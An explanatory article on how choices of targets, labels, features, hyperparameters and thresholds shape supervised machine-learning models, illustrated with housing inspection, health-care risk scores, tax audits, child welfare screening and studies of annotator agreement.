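# How experts steer supervised machine-learning models through labels, data and hyperparameters

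## How does a supervised model get its behaviour, and which choices are made by people?

Supervised learning builds a computer model from examples that come with answers. Each example pairs a description of a case with a label, the answer the model should give. For instance, a photograph may be paired with the name of the object in it, a patient's history with a later diagnosis, or a building's file with an inspection result. A training program adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs come close to the labels. The model can then produce an answer for a case that nobody has labelled. If the model outputs categories, practitioners call it a classifier; if it outputs a number that an office can use to rank cases, they often call it a risk score.

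Public agencies use such models to decide what gets attention first. New York City requires its agencies to report each year on tools that use machine learning or predictive analytics in decisions affecting the public. According to Vital City's *AI and the City* (2026), the report for 2025 lists 86 tools at 19 agencies, up from 31 tools at 11 agencies in 2022. The legal definition covers more than supervised learning, so the count is only a rough guide to how widely agencies use it.

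Housing inspection in San José, California, is a convenient example to follow from start to finish. The city has more than 4,500 properties with three or more units, some with hundreds of flats, and its inspectors cannot visit every unit every year. It had sorted properties into tiers by their past inspections and violations, but it revised a property's tier only every three to six years. A team from a fellowship programme set out to build a risk score to identify dangerous buildings sooner. Data Science for Social Good's *Data-Driven Inspections for Safer Housing in San Jose, California* describes how the team worked with the city, and *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani, 2021) gives the technical set-up.

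### From a policy goal to labelled cases

The city wanted to protect tenants, but no database directly records the danger they face, so the team needed a target, a quantity that the labels record and the model can learn to predict. City staff told the team that they cared much more about fire hazards and exposed wiring than about cars parked in front yards. The team therefore kept only violations likely to threaten health and safety. The model would predict whether inspectors would find such a violation at a given property within the next year, which is a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for danger.

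*Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) groups the choice of target with two others that teams make at the same stage: which inputs the model gets and which cases it covers. The choice of cases matters a good deal in inspection work, because records exist only for places that somebody inspected. The Bloomberg Harvard City Leadership Initiative (2024) describes a housing project that trained its model on city-initiated inspections from 2015 to 2018, on the grounds that the most vulnerable residents are often the least likely to complain. Complaint records would have underrepresented their homes. *Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model* (Kannan, Shapiro and Bilgic, 2019) reports that Chicago's health department made a similar choice for restaurants, using routine inspections and leaving out those that began with a complaint.

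Buildings that have not been inspected have no label. Over a year of past data, a model for the fire department in Paterson, New Jersey, picked 100 properties a month, or 1,200 in total. Aalto, Choudhury and colleagues report in *Improving Fire Safety Through Prioritized Fire Inspections* that the department had inspected 344 of these and found a severe violation in 29% of them. The condition of the other 856 is unknown. If the team had counted them as safe, the violation rate for the full list would have been about 8%, and a model trained on such labels would have learned to rank uninspected buildings as low risks.

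Features are the facts about each case that the model receives as numbers. The San José data included 1,657 features for 4,593 properties, covering building permits, past citations and violations, house prices and census figures. Some came from people who knew the buildings. City staff pointed out that every apartment block needs some work within five years, so a long gap in permits suggests either neglected repairs or unpermitted ones. The team also rode along on inspections to see what inspectors look for and what was missing from the data. The labels came from the inspectors' findings, and 43% of cases were positive.

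The team then has to divide the labelled cases into three sets. It uses a training set to fit the model and a tuning set, often called a validation set, to compare versions of it. A test set is used for neither, so it can give an unbiased estimate of the model's performance at the end. San José's team split its data by date. It built models from information available before 1 January 2014, checked them against what inspectors found in 2014, and repeated this for 2015 and 2016. A random split would have let the models use later inspections to predict earlier ones, which is impossible in practice.

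### What training does

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Cotra, in *Supplement to "Why AI alignment could be hard"*, uses the straight line y = ax + b as the simplest case. Its parameters are a and b, and each pair of values gives one candidate model. Logistic regression, one of the model types the San José researchers tried, is not much more complicated. It multiplies each feature by its own parameter, adds the results and a constant, and converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. With 1,657 features, it has 1,657 parameters plus the constant.

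To choose among candidates, the program needs a loss function, a measure of how wrong the model is on one example. For yes-or-no labels the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label that occurred, as Nalisnick (2023) sets out in *Machine Learning Under Human Guidance*. Take a building where an inspector did record a violation. If the model had put the probability at 0.8, the loss is 0.22; if it had put it at 0.1, the loss is 2.30. Confident mistakes cost the most. Training then looks for the parameters that make the following quantity small:

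J(θ) = (1/n) · [ℓ(y₁, f(x₁; θ)) + … + ℓ(yₙ, f(xₙ; θ))] + λ · R(θ)

Here θ stands for all the parameters, x₁ for the features of the first building, y₁ for its label (1 for a violation, 0 for none), f for the model's score and ℓ for the loss. The first part is the average loss over n labelled examples. The second part is a penalty, where R increases as the parameters get larger (it may be the sum of their squares) and λ sets the penalty's weight. The penalty makes the model less likely to fit quirks of the training set, such as one peculiar building with a dozen violations.

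Gradient descent is the standard way of finding good parameters for neural networks, and it works for logistic regression too. The program starts from arbitrary values. For each parameter, it calculates how J would change if that parameter rose a little while the others stayed the same. It then moves all of them a small step in the direction that lowers J, and repeats the process thousands of times. If the current model scores buildings without recent permits too low, raising the weight on missing permits reduces the loss, so the program raises it. Staff suggested permits as a feature, but its weight depends on the labels. Tree-based models, which made up most of the San José candidates, are also fitted to the labels, but by choosing at each branch the question that best separates positive from negative ones.

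### Why the score follows the labellers

If 100 buildings have identical features and 30 of them have a recorded violation, the model must give all 100 the same score p, and its average loss is −0.30 ln p − 0.70 ln(1 − p). This loss is 0.76 at p = 0.1 and 0.69 at p = 0.5, and it is lowest, at 0.61, when p = 0.30. A well-fitted classifier therefore approximates the probability of the label given the features. In practice this holds only roughly, because it requires plenty of data, a flexible enough model, a light penalty and training cases that resemble the ones the city will score.

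Suppose that 40 of the 100 buildings are dangerous and the inspectors miss a quarter of those. The labels still show 30 violations, and the best score is still 0.30. Suppose also that inspectors in one district record 90% of dangerous buildings and those in another record 50%. If the features reveal the district, buildings with the same 40% chance of being dangerous will get 0.36 in the first district and 0.20 in the second. More data of the same kind would only bring the model's scores closer to these two numbers. Nalisnick represents such habits as a table of how often annotators report each possible label for each true answer. Ordinary training uses only the reported labels, without such a table.

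The label in Chicago's restaurant model was whether an inspector had cited a restaurant for at least one of 14 critical violations. The city sorted its inspectors into six groups. In the training data, the strictest group issued such a citation in 40.6% of inspections and the most lenient in 2.4%. The model's most influential feature was which group had last inspected the restaurant. A last visit from the strictest group multiplied the odds of a predicted violation by 4.7, even if the restaurant had passed that visit. In a test on 1,637 inspections, the model scheduled all 99 restaurants last seen by that group among the first 234.

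Kannan and colleagues allow that these inspectors may be stricter or may cover worse restaurants, and the data cannot fully separate the two explanations. Inspectors later cited 43 of the 99, but the model learned to predict citations, so this figure is weak evidence about the food. Hagendorff (2020), in *Ethical behavior in humans and machines*, makes the general point that when training data record what people did, the machine learns to behave as they did.

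### Parameters, hyperparameters and decision settings

Experts almost never set the parameters of a supervised model themselves, though people often say they do. Nobody at San José's code enforcement office chose 1,657 weights. Doing so would have meant writing a scoring rule by hand, which is a different method. The definitions in the European Union's AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, make the same distinction. Training data are used to fit a system's "learnable parameters", validation data to tune its "non-learnable parameters", and testing data to evaluate the system independently.

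Those non-learnable parameters are usually called hyperparameters. They include the penalty strength λ, the learning rate, which scales each step of gradient descent, and the maximum depth of a decision tree. People seldom set them one by one. For the San José problem, Lamba and colleagues list four types of model with several values for each option, giving 594 combinations, which a program can try without human help. The original project team also varied the data and the period the data covered, and compared more than 100,000 models. People chose which models and values to try and how to judge the results. The team preferred a model that did reliably well over several years to one that came first in a single year, although picking the latter would have been simpler.

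With that many candidates, some will look good on the tuning data by luck, so the chosen model needs a separate test. San José ran one in the field. The team combined the 400 properties with the highest scores and the 400 that the existing system would have visited, about 600 after overlaps, and the city drew inspections from that list. Lamba and colleagues report a 30% gain in precision (the share of selected properties where inspectors find a violation) over the tier system on historical data, and say that the four-month trial confirmed the model's accuracy. The gain shows that the model predicts its label well, but neither account measures whether fewer tenants were harmed.

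People apply decision settings after the model has produced its scores. San José wanted the next 300 properties to inspect, about three months' work, so the score of the 300th property acts as the decision threshold, the lowest score that triggers a visit. If the city hired more inspectors, the threshold would fall and more buildings would get a visit, without any change to the model's parameters.

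### Who makes the choices

Four kinds of people shape a supervised model. The owner of the policy, here the head of code enforcement, is responsible for the goal and the budget. The domain expert, perhaps a senior inspector, knows what a dangerous building looks like. The annotator produces the labels, and the engineer turns all this into data and code. One person may hold two roles. An inspector who fills in a violation form is an annotator, even if they don't know about the model, and becomes a domain expert when the engineers ask which violations matter. The table shows who usually makes each choice and what tends to happen when nobody does.

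| Choice | Who usually makes it | What happens by default |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Policy owner and engineer | The engineer predicts an outcome that the records already hold |
| Cases | Engineer, with advice from the domain expert | Every available record goes in, complaints included |
| Labels | Annotator, under rules from the domain expert | Each annotator applies a private reading of the rules |
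| Loss function | Engineer | Each property counts once, however many people live there |
| Hyperparameters | Engineer or search program | The version with the best score on a standard metric wins |
| Threshold | Policy owner, through staffing and budget | The software's preset cut-off stands, often 0.5 |

The loss function in the formula above divides by n, the number of properties, so a three-unit house gets the same weight as a complex with hundreds of flats. A city might want to protect properties equally or residents equally, but unless someone changes the formula, it weights properties equally.

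Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, interviewed 15 data scientists in education and healthcare about how they settle on a target, and several described defaults of this kind. One was building a tool to mark essays on a six-point scale and adopted the most prominent metric in the research literature. The model that scored best on it almost never gave a six, because predicting the middle marks was safer. Some students submitted 30 to 60 attempts to get a perfect score that the tool hardly ever gave. Whether a pupil should be able to get full marks is a question for teachers, but here it depended on the metric until the data scientist noticed and changed it. Another interviewee, who was predicting complications of diabetes, switched from heart disease to kidney function because heart disease was hard to predict. The project was a demonstration of a method, and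 the interviewee would have worried more about the switch in a clinic.

In another case from the interviews, the expert stayed involved. A data scientist working on animal health records drafted rules for deciding from a dog's file whether it had diabetes. The data scientist then went through the misclassified animals with a vet and revised the rules, repeating this 20 to 30 times. Fifteen interviews are too few to show how common either pattern is. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) describes six months with a corporate data science team that kept renegotiating the problem it was solving and rarely worked through the ethical side explicitly.

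Selecting the most accurate model can also quietly determine who benefits. Lamba and colleagues compared how often models caught true cases in different groups, in San José's housing problem and three others. When they selected models for accuracy alone, they found disparities of 30 to 100% in all four. In San José they compared groups by median income, so the choice of metric affected whose dangerous buildings the city would find first.

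A city that buys a finished system is further removed from these choices. Under the AI Act, a provider is an organisation that develops a system or has it developed, and a deployer is one that uses it under its own authority. Cleveland is a deployer in this sense. It drives a camera car past its properties and uses software from the company City Detect to look for signs of neglect. News 5 Cleveland's *Cleveland is using AI to flag property problems and fight blight* reports that the software flagged possible concerns at 46% of parcels, including a missing door on a house that builders had not finished. City officials check the pictures before anyone receives a citation. Their checks correct the city's response to that house, but they correct the model only if someone retrains it with the officials' verdicts as labels.

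## What should the model be trained to predict?

The choice of target often affects a supervised model's results more than any other choice. It is also easy to get wrong, because engineers usually test a model against the same kind of label they trained it on. If those labels measure the wrong thing, the model can pass the test and still direct help or scrutiny to the wrong people.

### How an accurate model can rank people wrongly

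Most projects need a proxy, such as the recorded violations San José used to stand in for danger. If a proxy differs from the goal only by random error, the errors tend to cancel out over many cases. Label bias, a systematic gap between the label and what it stands for, is the serious problem. *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) focuses on gaps that differ between groups, so that the same label value means something different for each.

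Suppose a hospital wants to help its sickest patients and has a model that perfectly predicts next year's cost of care. Patients in group A cost $2,000 a year for each chronic illness. Patients in group B cost $1,200 because they live further from clinics and see fewer specialists.

| Patient | Chronic illnesses | Actual cost | Predicted cost | Rank by prediction | Rank by illness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
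| A1 | 6 | $12,000 | $12,000 | 1 | 2 |
| B1 | 7 | $8,400 | $8,400 | 2 | 1 |
| A2 | 4 | $8,000 | $8,000 | 3 | 4 |
| B2 | 5 | $6,000 | $6,000 | 4 | 3 |

With three places to fill, the hospital would take A2, who has four illnesses, and turn away B2, who has five. An engineer comparing predicted costs with actual ones would find the model perfect for both groups. To see the problem, somebody has to compare illness at equal scores. If H is a patient's health need and R is the score, the hospital wants

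E[H | R = r, group A] = E[H | R = r, group B]

for every score r, where E means the average. Patients B1 and A2 have almost the same score, but one has seven illnesses and the other four.

Engineers sometimes fit a separate model for each group to make predictions equally good for both. Mhasawade and colleagues point out that when the proxy is biased, this can introduce unfairness in the outcome that matters. In the hospital's case, separate models would fit the difference in spending more closely.

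### Predicting cost instead of illness

A commercial health-care algorithm had this fault on a large scale. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a risk score that helps American health systems choose patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary-care appointments. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply tools of this type to about 200 million people a year.

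The researchers had records from a large academic hospital for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015. Patients above the 97th percentile of the score qualified automatically for the programme. The hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling their patients who scored above the 55th. The algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, but did not use race. It was trained to predict each patient's total medical spending in the coming year.

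At the 97th percentile of risk score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory results also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. Costs, however, were almost equal at the same score. At the median, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. The algorithm predicted its label, cost, about equally well for both groups.

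Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of it cannot explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest transport, the demands of work and child care, discrimination and lower trust in doctors as possible reasons, but their data do not separate these causes.

Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the automatic threshold. To measure the effect of the bias, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, one at a time, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. This raised the share of Black patients to 46.5%. The simulation used the conditions patients turned out to have, which nobody knows at enrolment, so a real model should not be expected to reach that figure.

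The researchers then trained three new models on the same data, changing only the target. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%. Avoidable costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
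| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A hospital could defend any of these models on accuracy. The model trained on chronic conditions finds almost as much avoidable cost as the one trained on total cost, but the proportion of Black patients among those it selects is nearly twice as high. This is the best evidence in the study for how much the choice of target matters, because everything else stayed fixed.

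Doctors did little to correct the scores. Black patients made up 19.2% of those they enrolled. Drawing patients at random within each band of scores would have made that share 18.3%, and chance could explain the difference. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health in each band would have raised it to 26.9%.

Cost was an understandable choice of target, since the programme was partly meant to save money and the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost. After the study, the manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the company then kept the features and the training method but changed the target to an index combining predicted health with predicted cost. The excess fell to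 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%.

That impressive figure is based on a measure close to what the new model learned to predict. A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy, since a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. The figure describes scores, so it doesn't show how many patients later got better care.

The programme can also change the labels. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues re-analysed the case in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023), treating high cost as a yes-or-no signal of high need. Among patients without high need, 37% of those outside the programme had high costs, compared with 64% of those inside it, perhaps because nurses who watch patients closely also order more care. Only 1.3% of the hospital's records came from people in the programme, so this effect can hardly account for the original gap. The effect would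 matter more if a hospital expanded the programme and then retrained its model on the new costs.

### Which tax errors to look for

The choice of target can also affect who gets attention, even when the target correctly measures a real problem. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits many people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment for low- and middle-income workers based on their income and number of children. Some claimants get too much because they claim a child who does not qualify, and others hide income. The IRS's main programme for choosing which EITC returns to audit looks for overclaimed credits.

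In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) studied how this choice affects audit rates by race. The IRS does not record race, so the researchers estimated it from names and neighbourhoods and checked the method against voter records from North Carolina. For tax year 2014, they found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. Among EITC claimants, the ratio was 2.9 to 4.4.

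To compare targets, they needed data on errors in returns that the IRS would not normally audit, so they used EITC returns from a set of 71,878 that the agency had chosen at random for thorough examination. They trained one model to predict the dollars of overclaimed credits and another to predict the dollars of under-reported tax from any source. The features were largely those available to the IRS. They then simulated audits of the 1.45% of claimants with the highest predictions, matching the agency's actual audit rate.

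| How claimants are chosen | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| IRS practice in 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Predicted under-reporting of all kinds | 0.45% | 1.71% |

Changing the target reverses the disparity. Some business owners hide so much income that they appear to qualify for the credit. Finding that income can raise their tax bill by a large amount, while finding a wrongly claimed child can recover at most the value of the credits. The claimants with the most hidden business income are disproportionately non-Black. Errors about children appear on an estimated 27% of Black claimants' returns, compared with 16% of other claimants' returns. One likely reason is that people cannot claim an unmarried partner's child, even if they help to support that child, and Black Americans are less likely to be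 married.

The IRS keeps its selection method confidential, so these models only approximate it. The one trained on credits produces audit rates close to the agency's real ones, which supports using it as a stand-in. The choice of target does not explain the whole gap. If the IRS knew exactly who had overclaimed credits and audited the largest cases, the audit rates would be 2.31% for Black claimants and 1.23% for others. Prediction errors may account for some of the rest.

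Auditing a business also takes more work. The IRS spends an average of $369.70 to audit an EITC return with substantial business income and $23.09 to audit any other EITC return. With the broader target, the share of audits that go to these business returns would rise from 3% to 93%. Elzayn and colleagues estimate that the additional tax found would far exceed the additional cost, but the IRS has a limited number of trained examiners and would probably have to audit fewer EITC returns at first.

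Engineers must also choose between predicting whether a return contains an error and predicting how large the error is. Suppose one return has a 90% chance of a $500 error and another has a 40% chance of a $20,000 error. A model that predicts whether there is an error ranks the first return higher, while one that predicts dollars ranks the second higher, because the expected amounts are $450 and $8,000. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) reports that the IRS has historically predicted whether a taxpayer misreports, and examines how this choice affects people with different incomes. Among EITC claimants, Elzayn and colleagues found no evidence that this choice explains the racial gap.

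Even audit results can be misleading labels. If a taxpayer does not answer an audit letter, the IRS generally disallows the claim, although silence does not prove the claim was wrong. Black taxpayers are less likely to respond. In *Tax Enforcement*, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the IRS separate unanswered audits when it calculates how many audits end without a change, and the IRS agreed.

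The IRS has publicly acknowledged the racial disparity. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) reviewed its response in *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025). The IRS had developed and tested two new selection models and moved resources away from EITC audits, but TIGTA reported that results were not yet available.

### When extra data makes a model worse

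Adding features may not make up for an imperfect target. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that when the label is biased, a new feature can improve predictions of the proxy but worsen predictions of the true outcome. Many practitioners therefore take a risk when they add every feature they have and assume that training will ignore whatever does not help.

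The main example is crime. Courts want to know whether a defendant will commit another offence, but the records contain only arrests. Suppose two districts have the same mix of residents. In any year, half of the residents have an 80% chance of committing an offence and the other half have a 20% chance. Police arrest 75% of offenders in the heavily policed district and 25% in the other.

Now take the people whom the police did not arrest last year. In the heavily policed district, a clean record is fairly good evidence that someone is in the lower-risk half. In the other district, it is weaker evidence, because offenders usually escape arrest. Working through the probabilities gives these figures for the coming year:

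| District | Chance of an offence | Chance of an arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Heavily policed | 39% | 29% |
| Lightly policed | 47% | 12% |

A model trained on arrests would give higher scores to people in the heavily policed district, although they are less likely to offend. Without the district as a feature, the model would at least give people with the same record the same score.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general version. Let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the proxy, X the features already in the model and Z the feature that an engineer might add. Let Ŷ be the best prediction of the proxy from X and Z together. Adding Z changes the mean squared error on the true outcome by

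(E[Var(Y′ | X)] − E[Var(Y′ | X, Z)]) − 2 · E[Cov(Ŷ, Y | X)]

The expression in brackets is the improvement in predicting the proxy, and it is never negative. The last term depends on whether the new prediction moves in the same direction as the true outcome, among cases with the same X. If the prediction moves in the opposite direction, the whole expression is positive, so the error grows.

This implies that a single feature Z that enters the model linearly is better left out if, among people with the same X, it correlates positively with the proxy and negatively with the true outcome, or the reverse. The same holds if Z has zero correlation with the true outcome but still changes the predictions. Z can do harm even when the two correlations have the same sign, because it helps only if its slope for the true outcome is more than half the slope that the model learns from the proxy.

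The researchers also tested this on the health data released by Obermeyer and colleagues, which is synthetic to protect patients' privacy. They trained two models to predict cost, one on 150 features, including past spending and demographics, and the other on 128 features about current health. They counted how many of the patients each model selected had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. The model with fewer features found more of these patients at every programme size and also selected more Black patients. So a hospital whose only available label is cost can still improve its choices by removing features.

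Applying the rule takes outside knowledge, because engineers can calculate a feature's correlation with the proxy but seldom its correlation with the true outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had to simulate future offences in their test on 25,918 felony cases. Leaving the neighbourhood out of the model helped under some assumptions about crime and hurt under others. They recommend measuring the true outcome for a small sample if possible, and otherwise testing a range of assumptions that domain experts find plausible.

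### A disputed target in child protection

Mhasawade and colleagues list child welfare among the fields where researchers have documented problems with proxy labels. A well-known case is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which the county around Pittsburgh introduced in 2016. When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect to the county's hotline, the tool uses public records about the family to produce a score from 1 to 20. A call screener considers the score when deciding whether to send an investigator.

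The county wants to find children in danger, but deaths and near-deaths are too rare to train a model on, so the developers chose more common events. One model predicted whether the child would enter foster care within two years. Another predicted whether someone would report the child again if the county did not investigate. The county later dropped the target based on repeat reports.

Virginia Eubanks objects in *Automating Inequality* (2018) that both targets record what other people decided about a family. Neighbours and teachers decide whom to report, and officials and judges decide which children to remove. If they are quicker to suspect poor or Black parents, the labels will reflect that suspicion. Families who rely on public services also leave more records than families who pay for private help. Such records could well predict foster care better than they predict harm, the situation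 Zanger-Tishler and colleagues warn about. Gerchick and colleagues argue in *The Devil is in the Details* (2023) that the tool's design decisions amount to policy decisions.

The county replies that the score only informs the screener, who makes the decision, and that nobody removes a child because of a score. It also held public meetings and commissioned an outside ethical review. In a 2020 study in *JAMA Pediatrics*, the tool's developers compared scores with hospital records and found more injuries among children with high scores. This is evidence that the foster-care target is related to harm, but it does not fully answer Eubanks, because scores can rise with injuries overall and still overstate the danger in poor families.

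### Who should choose the target?

Experts are best placed to judge whether a proxy reflects its goal. A doctor can explain why a count of diagnoses misses people who avoid hospitals, and a tax examiner knows what an unanswered letter means. Obermeyer and colleagues stress that making better labels takes deep knowledge of the field. But medical or statistical training gives nobody a special right to decide whether a care programme should mainly save money or treat the sickest people, because that is a question about goals.

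Elected officials have that right in a democracy, and voters can remove them. Officials have also shaped tax audits, as in 1997, when House Republicans and the Clinton administration agreed to preserve funding for the EITC in return for stricter enforcement. But Congress does not require the IRS to put overclaimed credits ahead of other errors, so the agency made that choice itself. Officials also could not easily have seen the effect on Black taxpayers, because the IRS had no data on race.

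The people a model affects also have a claim to a say in what it predicts, because its mistakes harm them and they often know things that the records leave out. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) argues for collective choice, in which affected people have a say at each stage of development. It reasons that a few developers now make decisions with wide social effects, and that training objectives contain trade-offs between goals such as accuracy, safety, fairness and cost. Those stages include deciding whether to build a system, a decision that some of Allegheny's critics would want to reopen.

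Bachmann and colleagues accept that most people know little about machine learning, so they suggest that the public deliberate with expert advice or be represented by civil society groups and regulators. Choosing a target also takes less technical knowledge than choosing a type of model. A patient can have a view on whether nurses should go to the costliest patients or the sickest without understanding regression.

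It is harder to decide whose views count and how to combine them. Suppose an insurer, a hospital and a patients' group rank the three health targets as follows:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer | Total cost | Avoidable cost | Chronic conditions |
| Hospital | Avoidable cost | Chronic conditions | Total cost |
| Patients' group | Chronic conditions | Total cost | Avoidable cost |

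Two of the three prefer total cost to avoidable cost, two prefer avoidable cost to chronic conditions, and two prefer chronic conditions to total cost. Whichever target wins, a majority prefers another, and the order of the votes can decide the result. This is Condorcet's paradox, a standard problem in social choice theory, the study of how groups can turn conflicting preferences into a decision. Bachmann and colleagues use that theory to compare voting rules, but they do not test any procedure with real participants. A majority could also choose a target that neglects a small group with unusual needs.

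Another difficulty is that the IRS withholds details of its selection method so that taxpayers cannot adjust their returns to avoid an audit. That is a good reason to keep features and thresholds private, but a weak one for hiding the target. Government documents already describe what the main EITC programme looks for.

Experts could propose several targets, train a model on each, and publish who each model would select and what it would cost. An elected body, or a panel that includes affected people, would then choose the target. Obermeyer and colleagues' comparison of three targets shows that experts can do their part when the data contain more than one possible label. If the hospital's managers had seen that comparison before buying the score, they could have weighed finding 16.5% of all costs against finding 14.8% of active chronic conditions.

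## How should experts be asked for labels, and what happens when they disagree?

Once a team has chosen a target, it needs a label for every training case. Some labels can be taken from existing records, such as hospital bills and tax audits. Others, such as whether a comment breaks a forum's rules or how ill a patient looks to a doctor, aren't in any record, so the team has to ask people. Their answers depend on how the question is worded, and equally qualified people often disagree.

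### Asking about the facts or about the rule

Suppose a landlord bans large dogs and wants a model to find violations in photographs. The developers could ask people whether each dog is large and then apply the ban themselves, or they could show people the ban and ask whether each dog violates it. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) found that the two questions produce different labels, even though logically the labels should be the same.

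The researchers invented four rules for dress in an office or school, school meals, pets in a block of flats and posts on an online forum. Each rule prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each rule, they collected 2,000 images or comments and obtained 20 labels per item in each of two conditions. In the factual condition, people ticked which of the three features were present without seeing the rule, and the researchers counted one or more ticks as a violation. In the rule condition, other people read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then ticked the features that justified their answer.

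People found fewer violations when they judged the rule. The share of people finding a violation differed on average by under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and by between 15 and 20 points for meals and pets. Verdicts differed significantly between the conditions for 37.8% of the meals but only 3.5% of the comments.

People ticked 11 of the 12 individual features less often in the rule condition, so they were judging the facts differently, and the gap did not arise only because three boxes give a person three chances to record a violation. The gap remained when the researchers told people in the factual condition what the judgement was for, for instance that the clothes were for an office or school. Changing the order of the questions made no significant difference. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give others the benefit of the doubt in close cases, because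 a false accusation does more harm than a wrong description. That fits the results, but the experiment did not test it directly.

The researchers then trained models on both sets of labels and tested them against fresh rule judgements. The models trained on factual labels were less accurate and reported too many violations in all four settings. In comparison experiments, using factual labels lowered accuracy about as much as adding 20 to 40% label noise or discarding 50 to 95% of the examples. On the forum comments, switching a small language model from factual labels to rule labels improved its accuracy by 5.54%, while replacing it with a larger model that still used factual labels improved accuracy by only 2.12%.

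These comparisons treat the rule judgements as correct, which makes sense if the aim is to apply a rule the way people would. A landlord who wants the ban enforced strictly might prefer the harsher factual labels, although a stated weight limit would be better still. The labellers were crowd workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, so the size of the gap among building managers or trained moderators is unknown. If a model will be used to detect rule violations, a team can easily ask its labellers whether each item breaks the rule. If the team has already bought factual labels, it can at least collect a test set of rule judgements, as Balagopalan and colleagues recommend.

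### Imposing one definition or inviting many

A team also has to decide whether labellers should apply its definition or their own. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call guidelines prescriptive if labellers must apply one definition and descriptive if they are encouraged to give their own view. A social media company that wants a model to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive guidelines, while a researcher studying what different people find hateful needs descriptive ones. Röttger and colleagues argue that most teams had chosen neither approach, so their labels didn't consistently follow one definition or give a usable survey of opinion.

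To show the difference, they randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and asked everyone to label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The table gives the average agreement between members of each group, and kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
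| Say whether it meets the criteria for hate speech, using detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Say whether it meets the criteria for hate speech, using a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

People who had only the short definition disagreed as much as people who gave their personal feelings, so it was the detail in the guidelines that produced the agreement. A kappa of 0.78 means that people applied the same definition. That definition could still be a bad one, but because it is in writing, outsiders can read it and object.

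Balagopalan and colleagues point out that both approaches still ask about facts, in their sense, because neither asks people to decide whether a post violates a content policy. A company could therefore define dehumanising language very well and still label too many posts as violations if it asks moderators only whether a post contains such language. It needs to decide separately how to define the term and what to ask moderators.

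### Measuring agreement with kappa

Raw agreement can be misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two experts each look at 100 scans, each mark 30 as positive, and agree on 80. If they had marked scans at random at those rates, both would have said "positive" on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of scans and "negative" on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%. They would therefore have agreed on 58% by chance. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the experts actually achieve:

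κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would give, and a negative value means less than chance. Suppose the experts still agree on 80 scans but each marks only 10 as positive. All 20 positive marks then fall on the 20 scans they disagree about, so they never agree that a scan is positive. Chance agreement is 82%, and kappa is −0.11. The 80% agreement rate alone would not show that the experts have no common idea of what the disease looks like.

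This version, Cohen's kappa, is for two labellers. Fleiss' kappa, used in the table above, extends the idea to larger groups. In the group that gave personal feelings, chance alone would have produced about 67% agreement, so the observed 73.9% was only about 7 percentage points higher.

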